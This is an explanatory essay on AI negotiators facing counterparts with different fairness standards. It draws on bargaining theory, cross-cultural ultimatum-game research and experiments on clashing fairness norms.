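# How an AI negotiator should handle a counterpart with a different fairness standard

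## Two fair shares that do not add up

In bargaining, two parties who can gain by agreeing settle how much of the gain each will get. An AI negotiator is a program that bargains for a person, its user. The counterpart, who may be a person or another AI agent, may judge what is fair by a different rule from the user's, and this can cause trouble even when neither side is greedy or dishonest.

For example, a joint job might pay 1,000 dollars, but only if the two workers agree on how to divide the money. The user worked 70 hours and the counterpart worked 30. The user thinks pay should be proportional to hours, which gives the user 700 dollars and the counterpart 300. The counterpart thinks partners should split the money equally, 500 dollars each. Each asks only for what they consider fair, but the two shares add up to 1,200 dollars.

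Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They worry about it for AI systems in particular because two companies may each train a negotiator on their own idea of a good outcome and deploy it without coordinating with each other.

### The terms of a bargain

The surplus is what the two sides together gain by agreeing. The disagreement point is what each side gets if there is no deal. In the example, both workers get nothing without a deal (the hours are gone either way), so the disagreement point is zero for each and the surplus is the full 1,000 dollars. If the user could instead sell the same work to another client for 400 dollars, the disagreement point would be 400 for the user and zero for the counterpart, and the surplus would shrink to 600.

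Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that both parties must accept an agreement, so either can block it alone. The counterpart's idea of fairness therefore matters even to a user who does not share it.

A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept. Someone who cared only about money would accept anything better than the disagreement point. Many people don't, and the standard demonstration is the ultimatum game. In the version run in *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences* (Rustichini and Villeval, 2014), a proposer receives 10 points and offers some of them to a responder. If the responder accepts, the split stands, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who refuses an offer of 2 points gives up those points to block the deal, so their reservation value is above the disagreement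 point. How low an offer people will accept differs between societies. Experimenters also use a dictator game, which is the same except that the responder can't refuse.

A reservation value is the least a party will accept, whereas a fairness standard is the rule by which it judges what share each side should get. The counterpart may think 500 is fair and still take 400 rather than lose the job. If the user would accept 550 for the same reason, any deal that gives the user between 550 and 600 will work. Fair shares that sum to 1,200 still allow a deal as long as the reservation values sum to no more than 1,000.

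### What people count as fair

The equal split and the proportional split are two of several standards a counterpart might apply to the job. Some of the dollar figures below need an extra assumption, which the middle column states.

| Standard | What decides the shares | User | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Nothing: both sides get the same | 500 | 500 |
| Proportional split, by input | Hours worked | 700 | 300 |
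| Proportional split, by output | Work produced; suppose each finished half | 500 | 500 |
| Need | Who needs the money more | no fixed figure | no fixed figure |
| Customary or market price | The usual rate for such work; suppose the counterpart's trade earns twice as much an hour | 538 | 462 |

Dividing by contribution can mean dividing by what each person put in or by what came out of it, and these are two different standards. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, designed an experiment to distinguish them. They gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each (about 50 dollars) to invest, and randomly assigned each student a rate of return that either doubled or quadrupled the stake. They then paired the students and asked each to propose a division of what the pair had produced, as in a dictator game.

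Suppose one student invested 200 kroner at the double rate and a partner invested 100 at the quadruple rate, so each produced 400. Equal division and division by output both give each student 400, while division by investment gives the first 533 and the second 267. Other pairings separate the standards in other ways. Cappelen and colleagues estimated from the whole pattern of proposals that 43.5% of the students favored equal division, 38.1% division by investment and 18.4% division by output. The standard errors run from about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the order of the first two is uncertain. Even among students in the same year at the same school, facing a simple problem, no standard had a clear majority.

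It also follows that the negotiator can't tell which standard a counterpart holds just from the amount they ask for. Someone who asks for 500 dollars may believe in equal shares, or may believe in pay by output and think that 30 good hours produced as much as 70 slow ones.

### Writing a standard as a formula

A program needs a more exact rule than "partners share alike". A welfare function is a formula that scores each outcome from both sides' payoffs, and the deal with the highest score counts as best. Two of the best-known welfare functions are simple enough to work out here.

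The first comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If neither side gets anything without a deal, the equal split scores 500 × 500 = 250,000 and the user's proposal scores 700 × 300 = 210,000. If the user gets x dollars, the product x(1,000 − x) equals 250,000 − (x − 500)², so the equal split scores higher than any other.

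The egalitarian function scores each split by the smaller of the two gains, and the best split is the one with the highest score. The equal split scores 500 and the user's proposal scores 300. Any move away from 500 each reduces the smaller gain.

So both formulas favor the counterpart, but that isn't a neutral ruling against the user, because neither formula considers the hours. Formulas of this kind use only the possible payoffs and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs notes that the theory treats two negotiations as the same problem if they match on those inputs, however else they differ, and that critics have attacked it for this. A developer who builds an assistant around the product of gains has therefore chosen to ignore effort, perhaps without noticing.

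The disagreement point can change the split these formulas pick. If the user again has another client who would pay 400, the product becomes (x − 400)(1,000 − x), which peaks at x = 700, where each side gains 300 over having no deal. The egalitarian function picks the same split. This matches the user's figure of 700, but it depends on the other client's offer, not the 70 hours, so the answer returns to 500 if that client drops out.

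The two functions can give different splits when dollars don't directly measure how much each side values the outcome. Kıbrıs works through a case in which one side is risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of its share. Applied to the 1,000 dollars with a risk-averse counterpart and no other client, the product of gains gives the user about 667 and the counterpart 333, while the egalitarian function gives them 618 and 382. The egalitarian function also depends on the units. If neither side is risk-averse but each of the user's dollars is counted as worth double, it gives the counterpart 667 to keep the gains equal, while the product of gains still gives each side 500. To use the egalitarian function, the two sides have to accept a common scale for comparing their gains, and they may well disagree about that too.

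### Three disagreements that sound the same

Suppose the counterpart writes: "500 each is only fair." There are at least three quite different situations in which someone would write that.

In one, the two sides hold different principles. They agree that the hours were 70 and 30, but the counterpart doesn't think hours should settle the matter. A more detailed timesheet won't help, but talking about principles might. Elster (2010), in *Bargaining and social norms*, observes that appealing to a norm of distribution sometimes makes agreement easier in wage bargaining. This is plausible, because if the two sides find a principle they both accept, they can skip most of the haggling over numbers.

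The two sides may instead share a principle but disagree about the facts. Suppose the counterpart also thinks that pay should follow hours, but believes each of them worked 50. In the counterpart's view, the user spent 20 hours redoing their own faulty work, and the user's log leaves out 20 hours that the counterpart spent finding the client. The records are what matters here, and a compromise between "equal" and "proportional" would not address the disagreement, because both sides already accept proportional pay. Stastny and colleagues distinguish disagreements over beliefs from disagreements over welfare functions, and leave the former for future work. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because whether hours spent fixing one's own mistakes count as hours worked is partly a question of principle.

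The last possibility is that the counterpart holds no fairness principle and cites the equal split because it pays them 500 instead of the 300 they would get from the proportional split. If they had worked the longer hours, they would have used the timesheet to argue for the proportional split. This is exploitation, which means gaining by claiming a fairness standard one does not hold, or by adopting one that favours oneself more.

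Experiments disagree about how often people choose the fairness principle that pays them most. Cappelen and colleagues tested for this among students. Where the principles could differ, a student who always chose the most profitable one could have justified taking 59.3% of the money on average, compared with 50% where all the principles agreed. The students asked for 73% in the first case and 71% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido (2011), in *Self-interest and fairness*, used a similar dictator game that rewarded the two players' effort at different rates. The principle that fitted a dictator's choice depended on whether the dictator earned more or less for effort than the recipient did, and they concluded that dictators chose the principle that paid them most. In both studies the recipient could not reject the split, so neither measures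 how often people bluff about fairness when the other side can walk away.

There is also a middle ground, where people come to believe what suits them. Rustichini and Villeval asked people which splits were fair, had them play for real money at least a week later, and then asked again. The more selfish players had moved their judgments towards what they had just done. This happened only in games where the other player could not punish them, and even then the most selfish players did not call their own decision fair. A counterpart who came to believe in equal shares because equal shares favour them is not lying, and within a single deal may be impossible to tell from someone who has always believed in equal shares.

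Sincere people also ask for more than their own standard allows, which muddies things further. Cappelen and colleagues model a proposer as someone who likes money and dislikes straying from a fair share. The amount such a person keeps is

y = m + γX/β

where m is the share the person thinks fair, X is the total, γ is the weight on money and β the weight on fairness. The demand is the fair share plus a mark-up, and the mark-up shrinks as the person cares more about fairness. On their estimates, someone in the middle of the range who believes in equal shares and has 1,000 kroner to divide offers 350 and keeps 650. That was with no veto to fear, and a real counterpart would have to be more careful. But a demand for 650 dollars is no proof that the counterpart's belief in equal shares is a pretence.

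### Two opposite ways to lose

An assistant can fail the user by holding out for 700 because that is fair by the user's standard. If the counterpart won't accept less than 500 for the same sort of reason, the user gets nothing when they could have had 500. If the only choices are to accept 500 now or to demand 700 and risk losing the job, demanding 700 gets the user more on average only when the counterpart's chance of giving way is above five in seven, or about 71%. Stastny and colleagues saw this kind of failure between programs when they paired separately trained agents in games with several good outcomes that the two sides ranked differently. Pairs trained on the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, while pairs trained on different ones did much worse, although neither agent was trying to cheat the other.

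The opposite failure is to give the user's money to anyone who calls a demand fair. An assistant that agrees to 500 because the counterpart calls it fair will agree to it even if the counterpart worked 10 hours, and will then face demands for 600 that are also called fair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the incentive with an example. Two agents can get 12 points each by cooperating fully and 8 each by not cooperating at all, and one of them proposes a bargain worth 9 to the other and 14 to itself. Accepting 9 is better than getting 8, but an agent known to accept 9 for that reason will never be offered 12. The post also acknowledges that the counterpart may honestly believe that 12 each is unfair and refuse it with the same indignation.

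Guarding against one of these failures tends to expose the user to the other. The obvious remedy for stubbornness is to work out the counterpart's standard from what it says and does (norm inference), then move one's own proposals towards a deal that standard allows (accommodation). Stastny and colleagues found that flexibility helped agents avoid breakdowns but also left them open to exploitation. If an assistant will settle at either 700/300 or 500/500 and its counterpart will settle only at 500/500, they end up at 500/500. A counterpart who expects this has good reason never to consider another split.

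## What ultimatum games show across societies

An assistant that wants to accommodate a counterpart's fairness standard first has to find out what that standard is. Nationality seems like an easy clue to use, because the assistant may know it before the counterpart writes anything. The best evidence on whether the clue is useful comes from the ultimatum game, which economists and anthropologists have run with students in large cities, herders in Mongolia and whale hunters in Indonesia.

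### The first games, with students

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first ultimatum experiment. Güth recalls in a later survey, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), that he had a grant of 1,000 German marks and wanted the simplest bargain that still involved some strategy. If both players care only about money, and each knows this about the other, the responder will accept any positive amount and the proposer will offer the smallest possible positive amount.

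In *Experimental and behavioral economics*, Falk reports on 21 games in which students divided 4 or 10 marks. The average offer was 37% of the sum, seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half, and nobody offered one mark or less. A week later, when the players had some experience, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

Offers in later student experiments were somewhat closer to equal. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that students' average offers are usually 40 to 45%, that their most common offer is half, and that responders refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found similar offers. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) cites several, including one by Oosterbeek, Sloof and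 van de Kuilen (2004), for an average slightly above 40% and a most common offer of 50%.

*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared two-person bargaining in four countries, using a market game with several traders in each city as a control. Markets reached the theoretical equilibrium in all four countries, which suggests that differences in translation, currency and experimenter had little effect. Bargaining departed everywhere from what would be expected if people cared only about money, and it differed modestly between countries. Henrich and colleagues later saw little variation between groups of students across these four cities and Yogyakarta, Indonesia.

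### What an offer measures, and what a refusal measures

A proposer may offer 40% because they think it is fair or because they fear that a lower offer will be rejected, so the offer alone doesn't show how much they care about fairness. Suppose the sum is 1,000 dollars, and the proposer is sure that the responder will take 400 but thinks there is only a two-in-three chance that the responder will take 100. Offering 400 leaves the proposer with 600 for certain, while offering 100 leaves 900 two times in three and nothing otherwise, which also averages 600. If the chance is any lower than two in three, even a proposer with no interest in fairness should offer 400.

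The recipient in a dictator game can't refuse, which removes the giver's fear of rejection. Among students, the average gift then drops to between 20 and 30% of the money, and the most common gift is nothing. So a good part of what students offer in the ultimatum game is probably meant to avoid rejection.

A refusal is easier to interpret than an offer because the responder moves last and doesn't have to guess what the other player will do. The lowest offer they would accept is therefore their reservation value in this game. Their motive for refusing is still unclear. It might be a dislike of having less, anger at the proposer, or something that has little to do with fairness.

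A bigger limitation for studying fairness standards is that players in the usual ultimatum game did nothing to earn the money. Güth and Kocher suggest that players treated their contributions as equal because the money was a windfall, and so wanted to share it equally. If so, splitting the money equally and splitting it in proportion to contributions give the same result, and a 50% offer doesn't show which standard a player holds. Cappelen and colleagues found classmates divided between three standards, but those classmates might well all have offered half in an ultimatum game.

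Equal splits are less common when players have unequal claims to the money. In two experiments from the 1980s that Güth and Kocher describe, players bid at auction for the roles. Proposers paid about twice as much as responders, and hardly anyone then split the money equally. Offers were around a third of the total, roughly what responders would get if the money were divided in proportion to what each player had paid. Equal splits also became less common when other experimenters gave the proposer's role to whoever scored better on a quiz.

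### A formula for disliking unequal shares

Economists have built several models of people who care about how their share compares with someone else's. One of the most widely used, which Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999, drew heavily on ultimatum results. A player who receives x while the other receives y gets the utility

U = x − a·max(y − x, 0) − b·max(x − y, 0)

where a is the dislike of being behind and b the dislike of being ahead. At most one of the two penalties applies at a time.

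The formula gives the responder's minimum directly. Set the total to 1 and let the offer be a share s below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − a(1 − 2s). Refusing leaves both with nothing, so there is no gap and the utility is zero. The responder therefore accepts when

s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

With a = 0, the responder accepts any offer. With a = 1, the smallest share the responder accepts is one third. Out of 1,000 dollars, an offer of 300 leaves the responder 400 behind the proposer, so it is worth 300 − 400 = −100 and the responder refuses it. An offer of 350 leaves a gap of 300, so it is worth 350 − 300 = 50 and the responder accepts it. With a = 4, the minimum share is 44%. The minimum stays below one half however large a is, so under this model everyone accepts an equal split.

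A proposer may offer about half because they dislike being ahead or because they expect a lower offer to be rejected. For a proposer who is ahead, each dollar given away costs one dollar and closes the gap by two. If b is how much they dislike each dollar of being ahead, giving is worth it for its own sake only when b is above one half. Such a proposer offers an equal split even to someone who would accept a penny. When b is below one half, the proposer offers the least they think the responder will accept, which is also close to half if they expect the responder to hate being behind.

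The formula also treats an equal split as the reference point. It counts only the difference between x and y, not who worked the 70 hours. Modeling a counterpart who believes in proportional pay requires a different reference point. One simple adaptation is to let r be the share the responder considers fair for themselves. An offer of s then gives the responder r − s too little and the proposer r − s too much, so the gap becomes 2(r − s), which equals the old gap when r is one half. If the responder has no grievance when there is nothing to divide, the minimum acceptable offer becomes 2ar/(1 + 2a).

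The counterpart who worked 30 of the 100 hours will refuse anything below 200 dollars if they believe in pay by hours and have a = 1, or if they believe in equal shares and have a = 1/3. Even an assistant that learned this exact minimum would not know which standard the counterpart holds.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996 the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, played the ultimatum game and offered far less than students anywhere had. A group of anthropologists and economists wanted to know whether this was a fluke. They redesigned the game for people who couldn't read, and twelve field researchers took it to fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries. The players were anonymous to each other and played once, for at least a day's local wage. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, published the first results in 2001, and the 2005 paper by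 Henrich and colleagues gives a fuller account of 564 pairs. These are ten of the groups:

| Society | Country | Pairs | Mean offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Indonesia | 19 | 57% | not comparable |
| Aché | Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma | Kenya | 56 | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Achuar | Ecuador | 14 | 43% | 2 of 15 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 |
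| Tsimane | Bolivia | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga | Peru | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua | Ecuador | 15 | 25% | 0 of 14 |

(In Lamalera the experimenter showed responders made-up low offers, and players divided packs of cigarettes so that the game wouldn't look like gambling.)

The range of average offers, from about a quarter of the sum to nearly 60%, is much wider than any seen among students. No society matched the money-only prediction, but societies departed from it in different ways. Nearly half of the offers to Tsimane responders were at or below 30%, and they accepted every one. Hadza responders refused 43% of offers at or below 20%.

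The strangest results came from the Au and the Gnau, where many proposers offered more than half and responders refused these offers nearly as often as offers below half. Inequity aversion can't easily account for this. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a responder refuses a share s above one half only if b, the weight on their dislike of being ahead, is greater than s/(2s − 1). For a 60% offer, b must be above 3. A responder with b that high would throw away a dollar of their own to reduce their lead by a dollar.

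Henrich and colleagues instead explain how people play the game by how they share in everyday life. In Au and Gnau villages, as in much of Melanesia, accepting a gift creates a debt. The giver can demand repayment at an awkward time or in an awkward form, and large unpaid debts put the receiver in a subordinate position. People there often turn down very large gifts. The researchers give similar explanations for other societies. Lamalera's whaling crews follow elaborate rules to divide each catch among everyone with a claim, and 63% of proposers there divided the sum equally. Aché hunters leave their kill outside the camp for others to find and share out. Hadza hunters share too, but reluctantly, and some wait until dark to sneak meat home.

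These accounts are plausible, but the researchers fitted them to results they already had, and with a rich ethnography for each of fifteen societies, they were likely to find a good story. A more disciplined test ranked the societies by how much their livelihood depends on cooperation beyond the family and by how much their people deal in markets. The field researchers made each ranking by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed with both neighbors about the order, a method Henrich and colleagues admit is subjective. Societies that ranked higher on either measure made higher offers on average. Together, the two measures explained 68% of the variation between societies' average offers in the 2001 analysis and 47% in the 2005 analysis, which used a broader index of market integration and a statistic that corrects for the number of predictors.

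The researchers also tried to separate generosity from fear of refusal. They used the refusals in each society to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most money. Average offers exceeded that amount in every society where they could estimate it, clearly so in about half. Ordinary risk aversion explains this poorly. Even among the Shona of Zimbabwe, the least extreme case, proposers would have had to value a gamble worth $4.50 on average at 4 cents. But proposers couldn't see the refusal rates that the researchers saw. Among the Mapuche, the Machiguenga and four other groups, the average offer was just above the one that would earn the most under the most pessimistic reading of the refusals, so these proposers may have been either generous or cautious.

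Dictator games, in which the other side cannot refuse, provide a little evidence from three of the societies about how fear of refusal affects offers. The Orma gave an average of 31% of the stake, which was 70% of what they offered when the other side could refuse. The Hadza gave 20%, or 60% of their offers with a veto, and the Tsimane gave 32%, or 86%. The Tsimane, whose responders never refused, reduced their offers least when the veto was removed, as one would expect if they had little fear of refusal to begin with.

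### Measuring refusals properly

In the first round, responders answered only the offer they actually received, so where nobody made a low offer, researchers couldn't learn who would refuse one. To fix this, researchers in a second round asked each responder to accept or refuse every possible offer, in steps of 10%, before learning the real one, and the answers were binding. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports the results for 1,762 adults in fifteen populations, most of them new to the project.

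In every population, fewer people refused as the offer rose from nothing to half, but refusal rates varied widely. Overall, 56.5% of responders refused an offer of 10%, but the rate was below 15% in five populations and above 60% in four. The offer that would have earned the proposer the most was 10% in eight populations and 50% in two. Refusals of generous offers were not limited to Papua New Guinea. In six of the fourteen non-student populations, some people refused offers above half, and more did so as the offers grew. Other researchers have reported the same in Russia and China.

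The team also ran a game in which an onlooker could pay to fine a stingy proposer. About two thirds of onlookers paid to punish a proposer who gave nothing. Only about 28% did among the Hadza and the Tsimane, compared with more than 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli, two Kenyan groups. Newer work on onlookers also finds a common pattern with local variation. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes an experiment with children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, where the researchers found similarities in how this kind of punishment develops and how social norms influence it. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*.

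Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, then tried to explain the variation, using 2,148 people from fifteen populations. They measured market integration as the percentage of a household's calories that it buys instead of growing, hunting or fishing, which replaced an earlier ranking. Across the games, offers were 2 to 3.4 percentage points higher for every 20-point increase in the share of food bought. At that rate, a community that buys all its food would offer 10 to 17 points more than one that buys none. People who belonged to a world religion (Islam or Christianity) offered 6 to 10 points more than people who did not, though this estimate was less reliable in the dictator game. People in larger communities punished low offers more.

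Henrich and colleagues argue that markets and large religions spread norms for treating strangers fairly. But the figures are correlations, and people with such norms may also find it easier to trade. Offers in the games with a veto or an onlooker also don't measure fairness alone. Henrich and colleagues describe them as a combination of social motives and an assessment of the likely punishment.

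### Could the experiments have created the differences?

Some of the apparent variation between societies might come from differences in how the experiments were run. Stake size is the easiest of these explanations to dismiss. According to the 2005 review, raising the stakes up to 25-fold shifts offers by only one or two percent of the sum, and games worth three months' income gave much the same results as small ones. Some Americans still refused offers of around 20% when the total was $400.

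Framing has a larger effect. Calling the proposer a monopoly seller who sets a price moves the average offer by about 10% of the sum, and letting a trivia contest decide who proposes has the largest effect of any change tested on students. Two of the field researchers also used a local frame on purpose. One explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to sharing the fat of a hunted animal, which could well have raised their offers. The other invited both the Achuar and the Quichua as if to a communal work project, so the invitation can't explain why the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%.

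The experimenters' influence on offers is harder to rule out, because most of them had lived with the people they tested. Henrich ran the same protocol with three groups and got average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga, 34% from the Mapuche and 48% from graduate students in Los Angeles who knew him personally. How long an experimenter had already spent in the field had no consistent relation to a group's offers. Henrich and colleagues still concede that some of the differences could come from the people running the games. The second round used tighter scripts and largely reproduced the earlier results for the Au, the Hadza and the Tsimane, which makes experimenter influence a less likely explanation for three of the more unusual groups.

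Some of the samples are tiny, however. Only ten Kazakh and ten Torguud pairs played in Mongolia. The experimenter also paired the Achuar with the Quichua, and the two refusals are in the Quichua row of the 2001 report's table but in the Achuar row of the 2005 report's table.

Anonymity is another limitation of these games. Henrich and colleagues argue in the 2010 paper that it makes people fall back on local norms for dealing with outsiders, because they have no information about kinship, status or past favors. They also acknowledge that players may not believe they are anonymous, or may worry about what the experimenter thinks. The Psychologist reported that the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby was wary of reading much into such games, because people in ancestral societies would almost never have punished anyone anonymously. The practical problem for an assistant is that negotiation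 differs greatly from a single anonymous take-it-or-leave-it choice. The assistant's counterpart usually knows who is on the other side, can talk, and can make a counteroffer.

### How little nationality adds

An assistant bargains with an individual, so even exact group averages would be useful only to the extent that a person's group predicts their behavior. In the 2005 data, group membership accounted for about 12% of the variance in individual offers. The 2006 study found a stronger effect on responders: population accounted for 34.4% of the variation in the lowest offer a person would accept and 17% of the variation in the highest offer they would accept. The rest was variation among people in the same population.

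Group membership is less useful for prediction than these percentages suggest. If a clue accounts for a fraction R² of the variance, using it multiplies the typical prediction error by √(1 − R²). Knowing someone's population therefore reduces the error in guessing their offer by about 6%, and in guessing the minimum they would accept by about 19%.

A 19% improvement is modest but useful, and it is larger than the gain from other personal details. In the 2006 study, adding age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth to population as predictors raised the share explained by only about 7 points. An assistant making a 10% offer to a stranger would benefit from knowing whether the stranger came from a population where 15% refuse such an offer or one where 60% do.

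But the researchers chose those populations to be as different as possible. An AI assistant's usual counterpart is more likely to live in a market economy, where the averages are much closer together. Henrich and colleagues note that student samples may miss some differences, although the games they cite with adults outside universities gave results much like those with students.

Nationality is also the wrong unit for predicting how people play. The Achuar and the Quichua in the table live in the same community in Ecuador and often marry each other. The experimenter paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same mix of responders, but their average offers still differed by 18 percentage points. Hadza in one large camp offered 40% on average, while Hadza in smaller camps offered 27%, even though people often move between camps. The Au and the Gnau speak mutually unintelligible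 languages but played the game in the same unusual way.

An assistant cannot safely apply a society-level trend to one person, for example by expecting a bank employee to make a more generous offer than a cousin who farms. Offers were higher in societies with more market exchange, but in six of the small-scale societies, wage workers offered no more than their neighbors who did not work for wages. Wage workers clearly offered more only among the Orma. The 2010 study also found a market effect using household figures, but that analysis pooled households from very different communities.

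The worst mistake would be to treat what people accept as what they think is fair. In eight of the populations from the 2006 study, a proposer would have earned the most by offering 10%. An assistant relying on those figures might offer someone from one of these populations 100 dollars out of 1,000 and describe this as respect for local norms. But the figures reflect people's reservation values, since most people there would rather have 100 dollars than nothing. Average offers in the same societies were well above the minimum responders would accept, so people there evidently didn't consider that minimum the right amount to give.

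Language models make it easier to judge a counterpart by their society's average. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) gave a model written profiles of six small-scale societies. For the five where people had already played the ultimatum game, the model's choices broadly resembled the published results. But being able to imitate a society's average gives a model no information about the particular member who is bargaining. Güth and Kocher surveyed three decades of experiments and concluded that researchers still cannot predict an individual's play from observable characteristics.

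Knowing about a culture is more useful for thinking of possible explanations for a counterpart's behavior than for choosing between them. An assistant that knows about gift debts in Melanesia can ask a counterpart who turns down a surprisingly good offer whether they are worried about owing something in return. It should ask this whether the counterpart is from Melanesia or Ohio.

Windfall games provide almost no evidence, for any country, about whether a counterpart believes in equal shares or in shares based on hours worked, because both standards give the same split when nobody has worked for the money. An assistant could at most start with a weak guess based on nationality and let the counterpart's own words and offers quickly override it. If the counterpart's first message mentions the 30 hours, that is better evidence about their standard than the average offer in their country.

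## What happens when human bargainers hold different standards

Two people who each want more of the same $1,000 can usually find a deal, because almost any share is better than nothing. Elster thinks a shared norm can make wage bargaining easier, but that two competing norms make agreement harder than self-interest alone does. He regards self-interest as a mild passion, whereas people who argue from principle treat the outcome as a matter of honor and will hurt themselves to defend it. Elster writes that compromise is still possible if one or both sides "pour some water in their wine" and let self-interest win. Winter and two co-authors similarly argue that when norms conflict, the main problem is agreeing on which norm applies, not overcoming self-interest.

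If Elster is right, an assistant that invites the counterpart to talk about principles could make an ordinary haggle worse. The experiments support a milder claim, that clashing standards make bargaining slower and more expensive but most pairs still reach a deal.

### When no deal is left

Birkeland and Tungodden, in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, put Elster's claim into a model. Their project ran through the Choice Lab, a research group at the Norwegian School of Economics. A party who receives a share x of the money and considers the share s fair gets the utility

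u = x − β(x − s)²

where β is the weight on fairness, and having no deal is worth zero. Because of the square, a small departure from the fair share hardly matters and a large one matters a lot. The lowest share the party will accept is the one where u reaches zero:

x = (1 + 2βs − √(1 + 4βs)) / 2β

This is the party's reservation value, which is close to zero when β is small and approaches the fair share s as β grows. If the two fair shares add up to more than the whole and both sides care enough about fairness, no division is acceptable to both. If the shares add up to exactly the whole, an acceptable division always exists, however much the two sides care about fairness.

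Birkeland and Tungodden imagine two executives dividing a bonus. The first produced four times as much as the second, but market prices made the second's output worth three times as much as the first's. The first claims 80% based on quantity, and the second claims 75% based on market value. If the weight β is 8 for both, the first refuses anything below 54% and the second anything below 50%, so they can't agree. Birkeland and Tungodden consider 8 realistic because two earlier experiments imply average weights of 6.0 and 7.7. But those two averages lead to different outcomes. At 7.7 there is still no deal, while at 6.0 the minimums are 51% and 47%, which just allows one.

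The 1,000-dollar job leaves plenty of room for a deal. With fair shares of 70% and 50% and β at 8 for both, the user's minimum is 460 dollars and the counterpart's is 305, so any deal that gives the user between 460 and 695 dollars will work. The 300 dollars that the user considers fair for the counterpart is just below the counterpart's minimum, so the counterpart would turn it down. Both weights would have to reach about 50 before no deal was possible. So if this model is roughly right, a disagreement between an equal and a proportional split should seldom prevent a deal by itself.

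The model also implies that believing in a fairness standard can earn a bargainer more money. Suppose the two sides settle on the deal with the largest product of gains, measured in this utility. The user gets 650 dollars if the counterpart cares only about money, but about 581 if the counterpart believes in equal shares as strongly as the user believes in proportional ones. The counterpart therefore gains about 69 dollars by believing in equal shares, or by persuading the assistant that they do.

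### Typing for money

*Negotiation under possible third party settlement* (Birkeland, 2010) describes an experiment with master's students at the same school. Each student copied text for ten minutes, and a random draw then set the pay at either 0.75 or 1.50 kroner per correct word. Pairs of students took turns making offers on how to divide their combined earnings. They could see each other's word count and pay rate, but they couldn't talk. Each refusal reduced the money by 4%, and there was no deadline.

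The students could divide the money equally, by how many words each had typed, or by how much each had earned, which depended partly on a price set by luck. In a questionnaire afterwards, 57% of the 56 bargainers preferred dividing by words typed, 39% by earnings and 4% equally.

Despite these differences, all 112 bargains ended in a deal. All 15 pairs with the same word count and the same price split the money equally. Of the 97 pairs who differed in either, 49% also split it equally, although hardly anyone called that fair. An equal split often lies between what the other two standards recommend, which may have made it a convenient compromise.

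Disagreement mostly led to delay. Bargaining lasted more than five rounds for 22 of the 97 pairs who disagreed and for only one of the 15 who didn't. Across all 112 bargains, pairs took an average of 3.3 rounds and lost an average of 8% of the money.

This is weaker evidence against Elster than it looks. A pair could fail to agree only by refusing each other's offers until the money dwindled away, and because it shrank by 4% a round, they had plenty of time to reconsider. Some of the delay also had little to do with principle. In a dictator game earlier in the session, about a third of the same students gave the other person less than even the most self-serving of the three standards would allow. Birkeland found that this behavior was associated with costlier bargaining later.

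### Claims that people feel they have earned

A deadline makes failure more likely. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2003), pairs of students in Vienna played the heads of two departments in a firm. Whoever did better on a general knowledge quiz earned a salary claim of 1,660 points, and the other earned a claim of 830. Depending on a roll of the dice, the salary budget then usually fell from 2,490 points to 2,050, which was too little to cover both claims. The two had 15 minutes to agree on a new division by exchanging proposals and messages, and both got nothing from the bargain if they failed.

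Winning the quiz gave no extra bargaining power, since either side could block a deal. In earlier experiments with equal power and no prior claims, nearly everyone split the money equally. Here only 11% of agreements were equal splits, and winners received 60.5% on average. Before bargaining, each student had privately stated what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. On average, winners put the winner's fair share at 64.0% and losers put it at 61.6%, both close to the two thirds that a proportional split would give. In 13 of the 28 messages in which losers argued about fairness, they accepted that the better performer should get more, even though that standard cost them money.

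Even small differences slowed agreement. In 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares the two students considered fair added up to more than the whole budget. These pairs took 737 seconds on average to agree, compared with 435 for pairs whose standards were compatible. The further apart two students' fairness judgments were, the smaller and later their concessions tended to be.

Seven pairs, about 16%, failed to agree. Their fairness judgments were 4.8 points apart on average, compared with 2 points for pairs who agreed, but this difference could be due to chance because so few pairs failed. The gap between opening offers distinguished the two groups much more clearly. It was 27.6 points in pairs who failed and 13.7 in pairs who agreed.

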